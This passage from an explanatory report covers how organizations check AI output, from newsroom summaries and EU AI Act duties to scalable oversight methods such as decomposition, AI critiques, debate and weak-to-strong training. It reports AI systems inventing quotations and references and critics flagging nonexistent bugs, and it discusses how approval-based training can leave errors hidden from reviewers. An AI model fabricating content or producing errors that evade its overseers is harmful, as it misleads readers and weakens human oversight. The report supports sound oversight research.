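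Trattner obtained time estimates from Bergens Tidende, a regional newspaper that uses AI to write short versions of finished stories. The reporter who wrote the story needs between a few seconds and two minutes to check the short version, and an editor needs another minute or two. Writing a short version by hand takes three to five minutes. About one in ten of the AI versions needs a fix, usually for clumsy grammar or a missing point.

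The check is quick because the reporter already knows what the story says, so κ is very low. Someone who hadn't written the story would have to read it first. But the total saving is modest. The newspaper publishes 15 to 20 of its own stories a day, so even if checking took no time, the saving would be at most 100 minutes a day.

These figures are one editor's estimates. Trattner directs a research center that receives funding from Bergens Tidende and from VG's owner, Schibsted Media.

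Fjell-Ljom, a small local newspaper, has tried AI on a wider range of work, including summarizing documents and drafting stories. Vold (2026), in *Redaksjonen må eie arbeidsflyten, ikke bare testen*, reports that the AI invented quotations, mixed up dates and amounts, and left out important context. It repeatedly added quotations when summarizing meeting minutes that contained none. Adding a step in which the AI checked its own quotations reduced the problem.

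Fjell-Ljom uses fixed rules instead of AI wherever they are enough, and a person makes the final decision when a task requires journalistic judgement or an error would have serious consequences. But it hasn't yet built a standard set of tests to run whenever it changes the model or the instructions.

### Legal duties to check

Sometimes the law requires checks even if they don't seem worth the time according to the formula. The EU's AI Act has special rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Article 26 requires deployers to follow the supplier's instructions, monitor the system, and assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It doesn't set a maximum error rate or specify how many outputs to audit.

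These rules don't apply yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives a start date of December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring and credit, and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026) adds that deployers take on the supplier's duties if they put their own brand on a high-risk system, substantially modify it, or repurpose another AI system for a high-risk use.

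Some professions already have stricter rules. Since March 9, 2026, members of the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors have had to record in writing whether an AI output that materially affects their service is reliable, and a named surveyor must accept responsibility for using the output. For automated or high-volume work, the rule instead requires random samples at regular intervals (Pullinger and Rowlands, 2025, *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice*). It doesn't set a sample size, so a firm that checks ten outputs and finds no errors may have followed the rule even though its error rate could be as high as 26%.

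## Which scalable oversight methods carry over to ordinary workplaces?

The formula for the best checking time assumes that a reviewer who looks long enough will find the error. But a customer-service employee may never recognize a legal mistake in a letter about liability. Research on scalable oversight is about how people can supervise AI on tasks they cannot easily judge. Most of it concerns future AI that knows more than any human supervisor, but the employee already has a similar problem.

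### Sandwiching

Researchers often test supervision methods with an experiment called sandwiching. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) describes its three roles. A non-expert supervises the AI but can't do the task or judge the result without help. The AI can do the task but may not do it the way the person wants. An expert who takes no part in the work judges the result at the end.

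The experiment measures how much of the gap between non-expert and expert supervision a method closes. Suppose the letter firm's employees catch 40% of the legal errors in AI letters on their own, while a lawyer catches 80%. If the employees catch 60% with a new checklist, the checklist has closed half the gap.

The expert supplies the correct answers, which an ordinary firm lacks. If a lawyer read every letter, employees wouldn't need to check for legal errors. But the firm can pay a lawyer once to plant legal errors in 50 old letters, then have two groups of employees look for them, one with the checklist and one without. If the group with the checklist catches 60% of the errors and the other catches 40%, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 1 to 39 percentage points, so a test of this size can show that the checklist helps, but not precisely how much.

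In an early sandwiching experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022), people who could question a chatbot answered hard questions better than either the people or the chatbot alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed the data in *Confirmation bias* (2025) and found that, on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the chatbot were less likely to be right. Many participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the chatbot's answers to the rest. That strategy wouldn't help an employee who has to check legal work without knowing any law.

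Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people questions about law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language, which few of them could answer unaided. They could question GPT-3.5, now an old model, whose first answers were right 75% of the time. The participants were right 55% of the time before talking to the model and 71% afterward. They would have done better by accepting all its first answers, so a method that beats unaided people isn't necessarily worth the staff time.

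### Breaking work into separate claims

Decomposition means splitting an output into claims, checking each one against its source, and then judging the whole. For example, a letter may tell a customer that they cancelled on May 3, that the contract allows free cancellation until May 10, and that the firm will refund $80. An employee can look up the cancellation date and the refund amount, so only the claim about the contract may need someone with legal knowledge.

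Google DeepMind tested this kind of help on 1,918 sentences written by its Gemini models (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, *Human-AI Complementarity*, 2025). An AI fact-checker split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. Its verdicts matched those of high-quality human raters on 87.7% of the sentences. Majority votes of paid online workers matched them on 80.6%.

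On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was low, the workers were right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the AI. Using the workers' judgments for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then varied how much of the AI's work they showed people. Search results and quotations alone raised individual workers' accuracy on the 280 sentences from 69.3% to 73.3%. Also showing the AI's reasoning and verdicts brought no significant improvement. People did better when the AI was right, but they also followed it when it was wrong.

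When the researchers combined the AI's confident verdicts with the votes of workers who saw the quotations, overall accuracy reached 91.3%. Practice may explain part of this gain, because workers from earlier rounds could take part again. In the final round, the workers had improved so much that quotations no longer helped them, and seeing the AI's verdicts and confidence made them less accurate. An organization should therefore retest such help once its reviewers have some experience.

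The letter firm can copy the useful part by prompting an AI to list every claim in a letter beside the matching line from the customer's file, without saying whether the two agree. The employee then compares them.

AI seems good at listing the claims in a text. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers checked 410 claims that an AI had extracted from 15 texts. One claim misstated the original, 13 were unclear without their context, and the AI missed three others. The texts covered subjects such as biography and science, so a firm should first check a few lists made from its own documents.

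To check a number, the employee needs to see the calculation as well as the source. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a chatbot reporting that 31.3% of users left an online shop between filling a cart and checking out. The calculation shows that 67.3% of all visitors in the group filled a cart and 36% checked out. The 31.3% is therefore a share of all visitors. About 47% of those who filled a cart left before checking out.

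Law and colleagues built a chatbot that shows these steps when the user points at a number, and tested it in two experiments with 90 people each. In one experiment, participants rated wrong claims as less accurate when they saw the steps than when they saw program code or no explanation. In the other, where every claim was correct, participants trusted the claims more when they saw the steps than when they saw no explanation. The experiments measured how accurate the claims seemed to people, not how many errors people would catch in real work.

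Aids that speed up checking can also make people less critical. In *HoT* (2025), people checked AI answers about 15 seconds faster when the supporting facts were highlighted, but the highlights also made them more likely to believe an answer was right.

Neither linked sources nor a list of claims can show what a letter leaves out. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) describes a prototype that checks for omissions by comparing a summary with a list of key facts from the testimony. It highlights facts missing from the summary and statements that their citations don't support. The legal professional uses these highlights as a to-do list and makes all the edits.

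People can also break up a task before the AI starts work. Zhou and colleagues built a system that asks a non-expert a series of small multiple-choice questions about the website they want, then writes a detailed specification. The specification met 55% of the user's requirements, compared with 36% for an ordinary conversation with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 46% for Google's coding tool, which asked the user nothing. The paper's headline figure, a 54% improvement, is the gain over the ordinary conversation and the best of three results. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the gain over Anthropic's coding tool was only from 60% to 62%.

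Most of the users in this study were simulated by AI, and an AI model did most of the marking. Still, the idea takes little effort to try. Before the AI drafts a letter, an employee could choose between a refund and a credit, and decide whether the letter may admit fault.

Different claims can also go to different specialists. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) deals with questions so broad that each specialist can only rule out answers in their own field. A cardiologist, for example, might say only that a patient's problem isn't the heart. The paper shows that these partial answers are enough to estimate an AI's accuracy. If the letter firm's AI sorts complaints by department, the firm can use a simpler check and ask the chosen department whether the complaint belongs there.

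A firm that checks individual claims should still report the share of letters that contain an error. If each letter contains eight claims and 1% of claims are wrong, independently of one another, about 8% of letters contain an error. A letter can also be misleading when all eight claims are true, so somebody has to read the whole letter.

Decomposition carries over well to ordinary workplaces. It requires only prompts, access to the records and staff time, and it lets employees without special training check more of the work.

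### AI critiques for a human reviewer

An AI critique lists possible problems in an output. A good critique quotes the doubtful passage and gives a reason it may be wrong, so the reviewer can check it, whereas an AI grader's verdict leaves the reviewer to guess what is wrong.

The best-known experiment tested OpenAI's CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to criticize computer code (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). Contractors planted subtle bugs in code written by ChatGPT and described each one. To make the bugs harder to find, they also checked that an AI critic missed each one at least once in three attempts. Other contractors then reviewed the code, taking about 50 minutes per example.

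CriticGPT caught substantially more planted bugs than human contractors did. On code with natural errors, raters preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But it also reported bugs that didn't exist, and longer critiques tended to include more of these false reports along with more real bugs.

Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more complete critiques than contractors working alone, and reported fewer imaginary bugs than CriticGPT did. They often deleted its comments and less often added their own. The teams caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone, so the people helped mainly by removing false alarms. These contractors had a median of five years' experience with the programming language, and a reviewer who knows less may not recognize a false alarm.

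Newer critics do well on long, technical documents. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used an AI checker on published AI papers. It flagged 316 possible mistakes in 60 randomly chosen papers, and human researchers confirmed 263 (83%). In a separate test it caught 60% of 90 planted mistakes, doing better on formulas (67%) than on ordinary text (56%). If the planted mistakes were as hard to find as the real ones, the 60 papers contained about 438 mistakes (263 ÷ 0.6), and the checker missed about 175.

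The letter firm should expect fewer than 83% of a critic's comments to be right, because its letters contain far fewer mistakes than these papers. The checker made 53 false comments on 60 papers, or about 0.9 per paper. Suppose a critic of letters makes only a tenth as many per letter and catches 60 of the 100 wrong letters with one comment each. It would make about 177 false comments on 2,000 letters, so only about a quarter of its comments would be right. Checking all 237 comments at two minutes each would take about eight hours, which is a good use of time if it finds 60 errors.

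The organizers of AAAI-26, a large AI conference, tried AI critiques in a real review process. In a survey, participants preferred the AI reviews to human ones on six of nine criteria (*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, 2026). However, they thought the AI reviews were more likely to dwell on minor issues and to contain technical errors. About 49% agreed that the AI had overlooked points a human reviewer would probably have caught, and 14% disagreed. These are opinions, and some authors may have disliked a review because its criticisms were correct.

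Critics still have trouble with omissions, as shown by the seven planted errors that no system caught in Litvak's benchmark. A specialized tool may catch errors that a general chatbot misses. In the same benchmark, the commercial service Refine.ink found the most errors that no other system caught, but it cost a lot per error found.

AI critiques need no more equipment than decomposition. The letter firm can give a second model the letter and the customer's file, and ask it to quote each doubtful sentence beside the record that contradicts it. A reviewer should read the letter before the critique, because someone who checks only the model's comments won't notice errors the model missed.

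### Debate between models

In a debate, two AI models argue for opposite answers and a judge decides which is right. Irving and colleagues proposed the method in 2018, hoping it would be harder to defend a lie than to expose one. A judge who couldn't find the flaw in an argument might recognize it once an opponent pointed it out.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that in earlier studies, debates helped judges when the debaters could quote from a text the judge couldn't read. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. Much of this work used multiple-choice questions about short science-fiction stories, which isn't close to office work.

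Carro and colleagues tested debate on little-known scientific and technological subjects, with 507 people across five experiments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements, each taking three turns of at most 100 words. In a comparison condition called consultancy, a single copy argued for one statement, which was false half the time, and the participant could ask the copy questions. The researchers chose participants so that about half started with a mistaken belief about the subject.

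| What people used | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, one judge | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvement after debate was statistically significant, but 57.6% isn't much better than the 50% expected from guessing. Debate's advantage over consultancy is also uncertain. Judging by the percentages, the groups had roughly 80 to 90 people each, which would give a 95% interval for the difference from about 6 points in favor of consultancy to 24 points in favor of debate. Letting the judges discuss the question after the debate brought no further improvement.

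People who were very sure of their answer after a debate were more often right. Answers given with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 made up 28% of the total, and 75% of them were right. A firm could therefore act on confident answers and send the rest to an expert, though one in four confident answers would still be wrong.

Replacing the human judge with a weaker AI model is risky. Debate raised GPT-5.2's judging accuracy from 85% to 90%, but lowered that of Gemma 3 4B, a small model, from 72% to 48%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy also fell, though possibly by chance.

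Other recent studies had equally mixed results. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges were right 70.1% of the time after a debate, and debate consistently beat consultancy. Jain and colleagues showed some workers two complete AI analyses of the same sentence, one arguing that it was accurate and the other that it wasn't. These workers did no better than workers without help, and significantly worse than those who saw only search results and quotations. Recchia and colleagues showed half their participants arguments for both answers. This didn't improve accuracy overall, but it helped on questions where the model's own answer was wrong.

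A firm can run a debate in two chat windows, but it needs a question with two clear answers, a judge who can follow the arguments, and evidence the judge can verify. For example, the letter firm may be unsure whether a contract lets a customer cancel after a price rise. One chat argues that it does and the other that it doesn't, and each has to quote the contract. An employee then checks the contract to make sure the quotations are real and complete. The debates in the experiment were at most 600 words long, which takes about three minutes to read.

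This is worthwhile only for a few disputed cases that nobody can settle by looking up a record. Gorbett and colleagues point out that oversight schemes like these depend on the checker not failing in the same way as the model it checks.

### Training a strong model on weak labels

Weak-to-strong generalization asks whether an AI can learn to do better than its teacher. Researchers use a small model in place of the human supervisor and a large model in place of a future AI that knows more than people. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes the usual procedure:

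1. Train the small model on correct answers and measure its accuracy.
2. Have the small model label new examples, mistakes included, and train the large model on those labels.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct answers, to see how good it could have been.

The result is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (large model with weak labels − small model) ÷ (large model with correct answers − small model)

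If the small model is right 60% of the time, and the large model reaches 75% when trained on the small model's labels but would have reached 90% with correct answers, the PGR is 15 ÷ 30 = 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the large model is no better than the small one, and 1 means it does as well as it would have with correct answers.

In the original experiments, reported in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), GPT-4 learned language tasks from a model at the level of GPT-2 and typically recovered about half the performance gap between the two. Changing the training method to favor GPT-4's own confident answers raised this to nearly 80%. But no method worked consistently on all tasks, and the researchers did not recommend using any of them in real products.

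Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports an attempt to have AI improve scalable oversight methods. Two human researchers spent seven days adjusting existing methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) score of 0.23 on the task of choosing the better of two chatbot answers. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days, at a cost of about $18,000, and reached 0.97. Their best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics but only 0.47 on code.

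These results came from two small models. When the researchers tried one of the AI's best ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's normal training system, the improvement was 0.5 points, which could easily be chance (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). They suspect they applied the idea badly, but also note that such ideas tend to exploit features of the models and data where the AI found them.

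Most deployers can't use weak-to-strong training because they don't control how their supplier trains the model. A firm with machine-learning staff could train an openly available model on its reviewers' verdicts, but it would need correct answers to tell whether the model had become better than the reviewers or only learned their mistakes. Anthropic's AI researchers also depended on an answer key, since they improved their methods by submitting predictions and getting PGR scores back.

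### Human checkpoints in AI-assisted research

A trial from June 2026 comes closer to ordinary work, because the AI had to produce a whole research report from real data. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026) ran 280 social-science projects with Claude Sonnet 4.6, using data from three modern health surveys and a set of Chinese population registers from the 18th to early 20th centuries.

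In 100 of the projects, the AI did everything from choosing a question to writing the paper. In another 100, fixed computer code prepared the data and did the statistics, and a person had to approve the research question, then the plan for separating cause and effect from coincidence, then the finished paper. The person approved the question and the plan before seeing any results, so an attractive finding couldn't influence those decisions.

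Three expert reviewers, who weren't told which version had produced each project, found critical failures in 72% of the projects the AI ran alone and in 16% of those with checkpoints and fixed code. Invented references and other fabrications were the main problem in 21 of the projects the AI ran alone and in three of the others.

Zhu and colleagues classed projects that a person stopped at a checkpoint as contained failures and left them out of the failure count. That makes sense if the aim is to keep bad papers from being published, but a stopped project produces no usable paper. Among the 100 projects with checkpoints, 35 didn't have a credible plan for showing cause and effect, but only 16 counted as failures, presumably because a person stopped many of the others. If every project with a serious weakness counted as a failure, the failure rate with checkpoints would be at least 35%. That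 is about half the rate without checkpoints, while the reported rate is less than a quarter of it.

The record of a stopped project also reveals that it had checkpoints, so the reviewers can't have been fully blind in those cases.

The other 80 projects tested the checkpoints and the fixed code separately:

| | Human checkpoints | No human checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code handles the data | 4 of 20 failed (20%) | 7 of 20 failed (35%) |
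| The AI handles the data | 9 of 20 failed (45%) | 14 of 20 failed (70%) |

Across both rows, 13 of 40 projects with checkpoints failed, compared with 21 of 40 without them. The 95% interval for this difference runs from about 1 point favoring no checkpoints to 41 points favoring checkpoints. The evidence for fixed code is stronger: 11 of 40 projects with it failed, compared with 23 of 40 without it, and the interval is about 9 to 51 points. The trial therefore supports the whole package better than human checkpoints alone. It also didn't measure how long people spent at the checkpoints, so it can't show whether they were worth the time.

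The letter firm could divide the work the same way. The billing system would calculate refunds, an employee would decide what to offer the customer before seeing a draft, and someone would approve the final letter. The firm should separately count letters sent correctly, letters sent with an error, and letters stopped. Otherwise a reviewer could lower the error rate by stopping every difficult letter, leaving those customers waiting for an answer.

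### When reviewers can't recognize a good answer

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute consider a plan to let AI do the research needed to make more advanced AI safe. They argue that human review can fail on tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One example is deciding what a set of laboratory tests implies about how an AI will behave in the real world.

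They argue that training AI partly on human approval discourages the mistakes people notice but not the ones they miss, so the remaining errors are concentrated where reviewers are weakest. AI may also make mistakes that no person would, which reviewers don't think to look for. It produces more work than people have time to check, and its outputs may share the same hidden mistake. Eventually, its arguments may become too difficult for people to follow.

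Even if each piece of work is sound, people can combine the pieces badly. Ten papers that support the same conclusion are much weaker evidence if they share one doubtful assumption. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that decomposition or debate can fully solve this. Some of the smaller questions will still require difficult judgement, and existing methods don't show how to combine uncertain answers that depend on one another.

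This is an argument about future research, not a measurement of how often reviewers fail. Much office work doesn't fit it. A refund amount has a clear right answer, and most people recognize a polite apology even though no formula defines one. The argument applies better to a market forecast, a legal strategy or a recommendation to close a branch, any of which can convince every reviewer and still be wrong.

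The point about approval applies even to simple letters if the firm keeps adjusting its prompt to please its reviewers. Suppose the letters contain 100 errors a month, and reviewers can recognize 60 of them but would never notice the other 40. The firm changes the prompt whenever reviewers report a mistake, which eventually prevents 50 of the 60. Total errors have then fallen by half, but the errors reviewers log have fallen by 83%, from 60 to 10, so the log overstates the improvement. The reviewers' catch rate has dropped from 60% to 20%, and 40 wrong letters still reach customers every month.

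Shared assumptions are also common in offices. A manager may receive separate AI reports on hiring, stock and office space that all recommend expansion because they use the same sales forecast. Asking for the three most important assumptions behind each report would make the shared forecast easier to notice. The manager could then have someone check the forecast instead of reading another report.

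Most organizations can correct their mistakes more easily than AI safety researchers can. Bowkis and colleagues point out that most fields correct their mistakes over time, because later work or real events expose them, but they fear that a mistaken safety assessment could lead to a catastrophe before anyone can correct it. A firm that sends a wrong letter can usually apologize and change its procedure, and it can try a new AI on a few hundred letters before using it for all of them. Organizations lose this advantage when a decision is hard to reverse, such as dismissing an employee, or when its results never become known.
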